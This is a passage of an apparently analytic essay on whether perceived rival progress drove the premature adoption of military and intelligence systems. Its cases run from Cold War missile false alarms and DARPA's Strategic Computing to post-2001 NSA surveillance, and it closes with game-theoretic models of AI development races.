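Construction at Thule, in Greenland, began in May 1958, and crews installed some equipment while engineers were still developing it. The station began operating at the end of September 1960. Each of its four detection radars swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one above the other. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would use the two crossings to calculate where the missile was going.

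On 5 October the moon rose through the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, through the upper one. The display at NORAD went to level five, the highest alarm level at the time. But the computer predicted no points of impact, and a missile would have completed most of its flight in those 20 minutes. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

Other accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* said bombers were poised on runways across the continent. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats a story that the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but adds that accounts differ over whether anyone panicked. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a technician's memoir of Thule, says that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters, stayed locked for hours, but NORAD's centre there did not open until 1966. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The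 Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a secret study for the Pentagon, agree with Ray that NORAD recognised the alarm as false, and add that SAC did too. Military historians may flatter the military, but these had less need to reassure their readers, who held clearances.

The Air Force had told the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but according to McManus, the engineers had apparently not considered that the station's beams were powerful enough to reach the moon and return. A longer trial would almost certainly have caught the fault, since it appeared within days, although more design time might not have. The station officially opened before its final calibration and much of its testing.

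Thule also opened without a tracking radar, which the designers had included partly to reduce false alarms. The main reason was that the Defense Department had capped the cost of the first two stations and NORAD's display at $822.7 million. Wainstein and colleagues found that the Air Force also accepted a limited capability in order to stay close to its target dates. With more money or a later opening, Thule might have had its tracker from the start. Crews finished building one in July 1961.

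Engineers quickly solved the moon problem. A radar echo takes more than two seconds to return from the moon, so they made the receivers change frequency every second and a half whenever the moon was due to rise. By the time an echo returned, the receivers were tuned to a different frequency. Vehicles driving near the antennas then caused more false alarms, and so did the growing number of satellites until engineers installed another fix in July 1961. Perceived Soviet progress had brought Thule into service before its testing was finished, but this did little damage because the people receiving its warnings were not yet inclined to believe them.

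### The NORAD computers, 1979 and 1980

NORAD began planning new computers in 1966, for a programme it called 427M. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ordered it to use the standard computers chosen for military headquarters worldwide. NORAD protested. These computers had not been built for real-time work, which means processing data as it arrives, and NORAD's programmers spent nearly $3 million a year to make the standard software work. They had to postpone 49 of the missile warning system's requirements because they lacked computing capacity.

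These figures come from *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress. GAO also blamed muddled management, since eight contractors reported to four Air Force offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The system was due in 1976 but was delayed by five years.

Hart and Goldwater put more of the blame on procurement law. The Air Force had to replace warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, and an upgrade typically took five to seven years, by which time the equipment was usually obsolete. They wanted Congress to exempt the warning system. GAO disagreed, because buying 427M had taken a normal 34 months and the delays came afterwards, when engineers tried to make the machines work. The law was named after Jack Brooks, the congressman who requested GAO's report, so he had an interest in the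 answer. GAO's dates still support its conclusion about 427M, but they don't show that the rules were sensible.

The United States had a missile warning system because it feared the Soviet Union, but neither investigation traced any decision about the new computers to news of Soviet progress. Although the programme was slow, NORAD still relied on it too early. On GAO's timetable, the equipment became operational around September 1979 but testing was due to last until November 1981, so NORAD spent about two years taking real warnings from a system that engineers were still testing.

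On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him on board. Officers contacted radar stations, which had detected no missiles.

According to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was running a simulated attack to test its computers, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported instead that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. He could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had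 caused it.

The crucial mistake was testing on the live system. NORAD officers had seen the danger and asked for a separate computer, but their request was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, and officials approved the purchase in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. This fits the later steps of the critics' argument well, because a missing safeguard led directly to a failure, but the safeguard was missing because of a decision to save money, not an effort to keep up with a rival.

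The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC rang NORAD, which had detected nothing. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because bombers caught on the ground would be destroyed. The display cleared, and then showed land-based missiles on the way. Soon the Pentagon's screens also showed an attack, but with different numbers of missiles.

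A faulty 46-cent chip caused the first alarm. To check that its lines to the other command posts were working, NORAD continually sent them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the system in the same way to find the fault, the chip caused a second alarm and SAC's crews went back to their bombers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, says that engineers had changed the software after the first alarm to catch a repeat, but the change did not immediately identify the error.

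The design faults were worse than the chip failure, which can happen even in a well-made system. The system used a mock attack warning as its routine test message, did not adequately check that the outgoing message matched the data, and gave NORAD no way to see what it was sending. Engineers corrected all three faults. SAC's duty officers also received new orders to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors' own data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. All of these changes were possible with technology available when NORAD first planned the system.

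Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the June warning was false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different things. The officers could check the warning because they knew roughly how the computers reached their results and could look at the readings behind them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that people normally cannot see how an AI system reaches its conclusions, which would make such a check harder.

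The officers' performance reassured Hart and Goldwater, who said the country had never been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is far short of sending it to attack. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that more false alerts were likely but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Governments still give this assurance when they promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

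The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officers might have been much readier to believe the same alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Human judgement worked in 1979 and 1980 partly because nobody was expecting a war. The November incident alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, enough that he complained to Carter in secret. The State Department replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable.

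### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. He did not believe the United States would begin a war with five missiles, because it would need a huge first strike to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing.

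Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very tense. This is the kind of situation that worried Sagan, but Petrov still judged the alarm correctly. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time improving Oko's software and took shifts at the control centre to stay familiar with the system. That background was an unusual advantage, because an officer who knew Oko only as a user might have trusted it more.

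The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like a rocket's flame. To avoid this confusion, Oko's designers had chosen orbits from which the satellites would normally see a missile against black space. But around the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and a satellite happened to line up. Soviet engineers later compared the readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit. As at Thule, a natural event had created a case that the designers had not covered.

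Accounts of Petrov's story often say that Moscow rushed Oko into service to keep up with the Americans, and there is some evidence that it was at least rushed. Russia Matters, drawing on histories of the period, says that Oko entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. An account on armscontrol.ru also says that the hardware was rushed, and that investigators preferred to blame human error. Petrov believed the investigators were trying to make him a scapegoat, so he had a personal reason to stress the system's faults, but its false report of five missiles is fairly good evidence that it had some.

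The American part of the claim is much weaker. The United States did have a lead, since it put its first operational warning satellite into orbit in 1971. A year later Soviet planners drafted a system that would combine radars with satellites, but *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) traces that draft to an attempt to organise several Soviet programmes for missile defence and space surveillance. Oko entered service ten years after the draft, and two large new radars opened five years late. A country racing to catch up would presumably have moved faster, though officials in a late programme can still cut the last tests to meet a deadline. Historians of the system have not produced a Soviet document that moved Oko's date forward because of the American satellites.

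Calling Petrov the man who saved the world, as films and articles often do, probably overstates his role, because it assumes that Soviet leaders would have fired as soon as the system reported an attack. American plans included that option, but Soviet forces were organised mainly to survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards. Podvig adds that the warning system had a limited role and that its planners cared about detecting a large attack, not a few isolated launches. Soviet commanders therefore had some reason to doubt a report of five missiles, whoever was on duty. *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) mentions that other officers were sceptical too. Petrov still spared his superiors a decision they would have had to make in minutes.

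### Operation RYaN

While Oko's engineers were trying to detect missiles in flight, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, was trying to predict an attack before it began. Its head, Yuri Andropov, announced this effort in May 1981 as Operation RYaN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board finished in February 1990 and the government declassified in 2015.

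The board described a KGB computer model, in use from 1979, that measured Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB gave it about 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data, weighted by importance. Soviet experts thought their country was safe at 60 percent or above and dangerously inferior below 40 percent. If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military would have to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 it had fallen to 45.

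This number expressed perceived rival progress, and part of it was accurate. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and the United States was rearming and about to station missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. But the model's developers had chosen its weights partly by asking what had decided the Second World War, so the number was less objective than it looked. It also did not measure American leaders' intentions, and a country can fall to 45 percent of a rival's strength without the rival planning to attack it.

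KGB officers abroad were supposed to supply the evidence of intentions by watching for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. Moscow required them to report alarming information whether or not they believed it. Headquarters then read these reports as support for its fears and asked for more.

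Haste does not explain this failure very well, because an extra year of testing would not have changed a rule that told officers to leave out their own doubts. RYaN also lacked a quick, independent way to prove an alarm wrong, which had saved the other systems. Petrov needed to wait only a few minutes for the radars, but a KGB analyst expecting war within months could take each quiet week as a sign that the enemy was hiding its preparations.

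In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The extent of Moscow's fear is still disputed. Jones (2013) suggests in *The 1983 War Scare*, a large collection of documents, that Soviet talk of war mixed bluster with genuine worry. The advisory board thought that the fear was probably real and that American intelligence had been wrong to dismiss it.

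Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert during the exercise and advised against raising the American alert in response. The board thought he had made the right decision, but on instinct, without knowing how seriously Moscow was taking the exercise.

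## 1983 to 2013: Japan's computer project and the surveillance that followed September 11

During the Cold War, American officials often feared both Soviet progress and a sudden Soviet attack, so it's hard to tell which fear made them hurry. The two fears overlapped less in two later episodes. In the early 1980s Japan seemed to be overtaking the United States in computing, but nobody expected it to attack. Al-Qaeda did attack in September 2001, but it had no advanced technology for American agencies to match.

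### The Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build what it called a fifth generation of computers, and its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began work the next year. The machines were meant to use formal logic to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, with many processors working at once. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the project was billed as a multibillion-dollar effort, comparable to the American moon landing, to leapfrog American technology with a computer that could think and talk.

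Gaines recalls in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that Japan's fifth-generation computer proposal shocked Western researchers, who soon redirected their own work to match it. Their fear of falling behind had some basis, since Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade.

The project was much smaller than advertised. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built five models of a parallel computer. One had 512 processors, and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* calls it the fastest and largest machine of its kind. But when the ministry ended the project in 1992, Tech Monitor reported that most of the companies involved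 had built only one-off prototypes. A New York Times story from that June, reproduced by San José State University, said the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project's main purpose was basic research that would also benefit other countries, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. Earlier sources support part of this claim, though it is a convenient one to make after a commercial failure. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist, reread his own report from ten years before and found that one aim had been to answer the accusation that Japan only exploited other people's knowledge. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the research, especially the gains in speed from parallel processing.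 Americans had probably mistaken a research project, partly meant to win prestige, for an industrial offensive.

### How Japan helped to pay for Strategic Computing

The American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities and companies to do research for the military. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces DARPA's programme from its first proposal to its end. DARPA commissioned the history and then stopped funding it.

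Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, thought the field had been underfunded since the mid-1970s and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was announcing its project. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn gave competition with Japan as the reason for the spending. In the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the threat, but the three main research areas were the same.

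Cooper and Kahn both went to Japan to see the project. They came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper still used the threat in private talks with members of Congress, and later said, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

Others were sincerely worried. Michael Dertouzos, who ran a computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that Japan would bring American ideas to market first. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom DARPA had long funded, warned Congress of the danger and co-wrote a popular book about it. In April 1983 a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and urged the agency to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

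Congress approved the Strategic Computing programme that December. The belief that Japan was gaining was mistaken, and the men who designed the programme did not share it, but it helped them get the money, as did President Reagan's expansion of the defence budget. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993.

### A vehicle, a co-pilot and an adviser to admirals

DARPA's public plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised three military applications. All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules taken from human specialists.

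The first was a driverless vehicle that could scout up to 50 kilometres across country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, choosing its own route and identifying targets when it arrived. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and have to process rules at a rate of 7,000 a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. Its vision system would need a computer roughly 250 to 3,300 times faster than the most powerful conventional machines of the day.

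The pilot's associate would listen to and talk with a fighter pilot, watch for early signs of a fault and take over routine chores. If a wing was damaged in combat, the associate could adjust the controls to suit the individual pilot. The third application, a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts, would estimate what the enemy intended, suggest responses, simulate their results and write the orders for the one the commander chose.

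The vehicle was a white box on eight wheels, about the size of a large van. In May 1985 it followed a paved road for 1,016 metres in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route it had planned itself, and by November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and could steer around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 kilometres an hour. This was progress, but the vehicle was still a long way from being a scout that could survive a battle. The Army showed little interest, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and an easy target. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988.

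The pilot's associate produced some useful parts, but DARPA cancelled it as well before it became the electronic crew member of the plan.

Battle management did better. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, a program called FRESH monitored the readiness of ships and helped staff decide which to send where. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours. Another expert system, DART, helped plan supply movements for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI.

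The nearest thing to premature adoption was the Combat Action Team, a system the Navy installed on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. It went on a six-month voyage in the western Pacific although it could not keep up with events. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearances, so they had to improve it without seeing the secret information it held. But the Navy had put it on board for testing and had tried it in fleet exercises first, and there is no record of it causing harm.

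### Why so little of it reached the field

Fear of Japan led to funding for research, but DARPA could not order soldiers to use the results. The vehicle could become regular equipment only if an armed service wanted it enough to buy and maintain it. The Navy wanted FRESH because its staff already did the same job slowly by hand and could tell whether the system's answers made sense.

The demonstrations also made weaknesses hard to hide, because observers could see whether a vehicle stayed on the road and whether it reached the speeds engineers had promised by particular dates. A related vehicle at Carnegie Mellon sometimes misidentified tree trunks as roads in its camera images, so researchers had to mark the edges of a path with masking tape. Anyone who watched this could see that the vehicle was not ready to cross a minefield.

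Hurry did some damage to the research. DARPA added the May 1985 demonstration six months before the first planned one, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The contractor, Martin Marietta, bought mostly off-the-shelf parts to be ready in time, and the universities' better software arrived later. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher who reviewed the project in 1987, thought demonstrations drove the project too much. Engineers had spent their time finding existing techniques that would get them through the next test.

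Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, two of the country's most respected computer engineers, sat on a Pentagon advisory panel that endorsed the programme in 1984. Both dissented on AI, which they thought was less ready than DARPA claimed. They did not stop the programme, and the cuts that later slowed it had more to do with the federal deficit. Congress's alarm about Japan did not protect the money for long. In 1986 about $104 million was available, against the $150 million in the plan.

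A simpler explanation is that the technology worked too poorly for anyone to be tempted to adopt it. Vision software of the 1980s failed visibly, whereas a modern language model can give a wrong answer that is fluent and plausible. Strategic Computing is therefore weak evidence that agencies would show the same restraint with a product that looked finished.

### Trailblazer and ThinThread

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was already struggling before September 2001. It had long monitored radio and telephone signals, but its targets were moving to mobile phones and email, which produced far more material than its analysts could read.

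A small team inside the agency, led by William Binney, had built a system called ThinThread to sort this traffic as it was collected. It cost about $3 million by most accounts. ThinThread encrypted the identities of Americans, so analysts could not see a name without legal authority, and it recorded who had looked at what. General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, chose a much larger project called Trailblazer, which outside contractors would build. The agency dropped ThinThread in August 2001, about three weeks before the attacks.

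The attacks therefore can't explain the choice, but they make the later decisions harder to understand, because the NSA now had an urgent need and more money and still stayed with the slower project. In 2002 it gave the contractor SAIC $280 million to build a demonstration version.

Binney, two colleagues and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that September. The inspector general's audit, finished in December 2004 and released years later with heavy deletions, largely supported them. The auditors found that the NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent needs and was probably paying more, and waiting longer, for a less capable system. Some interviewees feared that managers would punish them for talking. The NSA disputed several of the findings. It abandoned Trailblazer in 2006 after spending, according to press reports, more than $1 billion.

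Hayden defended his decision in his memoir, *Playing to the Edge*, writing that his technical staff admired parts of ThinThread but did not think it could handle the whole agency's traffic. NSA lawyers also believed that it collected too much data about Americans, even in encrypted form. These are serious objections, and many systems that work in trials fail at full scale. But the agency never ran ThinThread at full scale, and Trailblazer did not work. Hayden later told senators that industry had been no better than the NSA at creating things that did not yet exist.

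Trailblazer was a slow and expensive failure. It never entered regular use in the form its sponsors had planned, so it was not a case of premature adoption. It mainly shows that urgent need alone does not get a system into service.

### Collection without warrants

The NSA did begin some surveillance quickly, relying mostly on equipment and company cooperation that it could get at once. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised it to collect international calls and emails without a warrant when it suspected that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom, including the records of very large numbers of Americans who were not suspected of anything.

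Under a 1978 law, the government normally needed an order from a secret court to intercept such communications inside the United States. The administration bypassed the court by claiming that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode the law. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, each time with a new intelligence assessment of the terrorist threat. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote the first legal opinions supporting it. His immediate superior did not know the programme existed. The court's presiding judge learned of it in early 2002, but the other judges did not.

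This was premature adoption in the second sense used here, because the NSA put the system into regular use before anyone independent could oversee it. The problem with leaving people out became clear when new Justice Department lawyers read Yoo's opinions and concluded that he had described some of the collection inaccurately and that part of it had no sound legal basis. In March 2004 the department refused to approve the programme. Bush renewed it anyway, then agreed to changes when senior officials prepared to resign. The court began to authorise the bulk collection of internet records that July. The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, and by early 2007 the rest of the programme had moved under the court's orders.

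The defence of the programme is that it was faster than applying to the court, which took time and paperwork for each target. Officials expected a second attack, and in October 2001 someone was posting anthrax to politicians and journalists. Hayden argued that if the programme had existed earlier, it would have found two hijackers who were living in San Diego. The administration also briefed a few congressional leaders.

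This defence is reasonable for the first few weeks but gets weaker with each renewal. The law already allowed the attorney general to approve emergency surveillance and seek court approval afterwards, and Congress was passing almost any counterterrorism power the administration requested. The CIA had known about these two hijackers and had been slow to tell the FBI.

The programme also produced few useful leads. FBI agents, who had to follow up the NSA's tips, joked that a new batch meant more calls to Pizza Hut. When the bureau examined a sample of tips from 2001 to 2004, it found that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist or recruiting an informant. The inspectors general of five agencies reported in 2009 that most officials they interviewed had trouble naming a specific success. Some senior officials still thought the programme valuable, and the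 FBI's count would leave out tips that were useful because they ruled out a suspect. But if the NSA had checked in 2002 how useful its tips were, it could have improved them or stopped sending them.

Bulk collection of telephone records continued under court orders. The public learned how large it was only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave secret documents to journalists.

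### Dennis Montgomery's software

In 2003 Dennis Montgomery, a software developer in Nevada, persuaded CIA officers that he could find hidden messages to terrorists in broadcasts by the Arabic television network Al Jazeera. His program supposedly turned patterns in the picture into letters and numbers, and officials interpreted some of these as flight numbers and coordinates.

In December the United States raised its terrorism alert level, and airlines cancelled several flights that American officials had named, including Air France flights between Paris and Los Angeles over Christmas. The French government wanted to know where the warning came from. According to the journalist James Risen, a French company then studied the broadcasts and found that the picture had too few pixels to hold the messages. The CIA stopped relying on Montgomery but did not publicly admit a mistake.

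Former colleagues told the FBI that Montgomery had also faked demonstrations of other software for military visitors. He has denied any fraud, and prosecutors never charged him over the decoding program. When he sued Risen for defamation, he failed to produce the software, and the courts dismissed his case.

This episode fits the definition of premature adoption better than any other since 2001. Officials acted on the output of a program that no independent expert had tested, and a basic test would have caught the failure. Frances Townsend, then a White House counterterrorism official, later told the journalist Aram Roston that hidden messages had not seemed impossible and that she did not regret acting on the warning. She has a point about the flights, since grounding a few aircraft does far less harm than losing one. But the same reasoning makes it harder to excuse the CIA for not checking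 the software, because the French check needed only recordings of television broadcasts and someone who understood video.

Secrecy protected Montgomery from this check, as it had protected the managers of MKULTRA. The few people who knew about his work could not easily consult outsiders. Secrecy also helped him afterwards. The government invoked state secrets in a lawsuit between Montgomery and his former business partner, which kept details of the work out of court, and in 2009 the Air Force gave his new company a $3 million contract.

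### When an agency needs results now

Fear of Japan's computer project raised spending on AI but brought little immature AI into use. After 2001, the NSA and CIA adopted unproven methods even though they had no technological rival to catch up with. Perceived rival progress is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for premature adoption.

The difference seems to lie mainly in how urgently each agency needed results. DARPA had ten years and no operation that depended on its vehicle. In 2003 the CIA was looking for a plot that might be days away, and its officers could act on a program's output the same day. They also worked in secret, where a failure was harder to see than a vehicle driving off a road. When the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, partly with China in mind, it assigned a team to get AI to working analysts quickly, which nobody in Strategic Computing had been able to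 do.

The comparison is limited because Japan was an ally and a commercial competitor. A military rival can create both pressures at once, as the Soviet Union did in 1960, when the Air Force opened the radar station at Thule before finishing the tests.

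## 2013 to 2026: models and surveys of how a race affects caution

Models and surveys can separate the effect of a belief about a rival from everything else that was going on. Historians can't rerun the 1950s with an Air Force that knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but theorists can invent a simple race and change only what the racers know. Pollsters can tell people that another country is building a weapon and see whether they become keener on their own country having it. Both methods leave out most of what made the Cold War cases complicated.

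### A race that only one team can win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre concerned with threats to human survival, published the paper.

Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. Theorists call this the safety-performance trade-off. The team with the highest score finishes first and switches on its AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, the AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster harms every team equally.

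A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team thinks it is for a rival to win than to win itself. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Every team therefore has a reason to cut safety, since a small cut could turn a loss into a win, but if the team would have won anyway, the cut only adds risk. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

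Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If one of n teams lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. The team gets s if it wins and s × (1 − e) if it loses, where e is the level of enmity, so its expected gain is about s × e × ε/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces ε more risk of disaster, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n). With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, two teams take full precautions. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 60 percent.

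More knowledge tends to make the race more dangerous. These are the chances of a disaster for two teams, worked out from the paper's formulas:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts safety because it needs to gamble to win. But if teams know only their own capability, the stronger one still wins, so the winner is reckless only when both are weak. If teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader has to drop its precautions to stay ahead. When capability varies widely, close races are more common than pairs of weak teams, so open knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the table at an enmity of 1. With less enmity and a narrower range of capability,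 secrecy is more dangerous than open knowledge.

This would be odd advice for an intelligence service, whose job is to find out how strong rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues admit that outsiders could do little to control what the teams know. In their model, a team that knows a capability always knows it correctly, so the result does not cover mistaken estimates such as the bomber and missile gaps.

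### What a mistaken estimate would do

The rule for an open race can still show roughly what a mistake would do. When two teams know the gap between them, the leader sets its safety at the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions, the rival would gain by cutting its own and overtaking.

Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and that one country really is 0.4 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, which would give it less than a 40 percent chance of success. Losing is worth as much to the rival as a 40 percent chance of winning, because the leader's AI works 80 percent of the time and the rival values that outcome half as much as its own success, so it has nothing to gain by cutting safety to overtake.

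In this example, only the leading country's belief about the gap changes. The rival keeps the same capability and a safety level of 0.4, and a tie counts as a win for the leader. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a later extension of the model, provides the formula for a country that thinks it is behind.

| What the leader believes | Safety it chooses | Winner | Chance of disaster |
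|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.4 ahead (true) | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| It is 0.2 ahead | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| It is 0.1 ahead | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| It is 0.1 behind | 0.1 | Leader | 90% |
| It is 0.5 ahead | 1.0 | Rival | 60% |

A country that is comfortably ahead but thinks its rival is close behind makes a disaster four times as likely and gains nothing, since it would have won anyway. Critics of hurried adoption fear this outcome.

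The case of overconfidence supports their argument less well. A country that believes it is 0.5 ahead takes every precaution, loses, and leaves the world with whatever its less careful rival has built. An agency needs an accurate estimate of its rivals' progress, because assuming that they are weak won't make it safe. In this example, overestimating its lead by 0.1 does as much harm as underestimating it by 0.2.

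The exact percentages mean little, partly because the team with the higher score always wins in the model, however small the difference, while real research involves luck.

### Adding luck

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the weaker state sometimes wins. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)], where m measures decisiveness, or how reliably the state with the higher score wins.

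If one of two equally placed states cuts its safety by 0.2 when decisiveness is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent, which is hardly worth the extra danger. When decisiveness is 10, the same cut raises its chance to 88 percent. States therefore tend to take more risks in more decisive races. The earlier finding about open knowledge also depends on decisiveness. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, with an enmity of 0.9, open knowledge of each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6, and less dangerous below that.

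They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell whether extra effort would bring results, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and they spent enormous sums on the project. In 1945 they tested the first bomb even though some of the team still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller had once feared this, but calculations had shown that it was very unlikely.

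The war explains much of this more simply, because enmity and decisiveness were rising together. But fear of a rival clearly mattered. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose, as Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note. As with MKULTRA, the belief that a rival was making progress explains why the work began better than it explains why the work continued.

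Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the missile gap is less convincing. They suggest that Moscow might have prevented a dangerous race by proving how few missiles it had, instead of leaving the Americans to guess from Khrushchev's boasts. But by their own figures, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, when it learned how few Moscow had, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after officials had corrected the mistake. Building more missiles is also not a cut in safety in the model's sense, as testing them less carefully would be.

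The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues also leaves out confident errors about a rival, which are a worse problem than the uncertainty it covers. They say that overestimating a rival may lead a state to put too much into capability, but they cite earlier work for the point. In their own equations, a state that can't see its rival's capability still knows the true odds of each possible value. Air Force analysts in 1960 had the odds wrong.

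Two further results are useful for judging agencies. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both sides become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. And if a government believes its rival cares less about disasters than it does, it lowers its own standards in response, even if it does not believe the rival is ahead.

### Waiting, or deploying now

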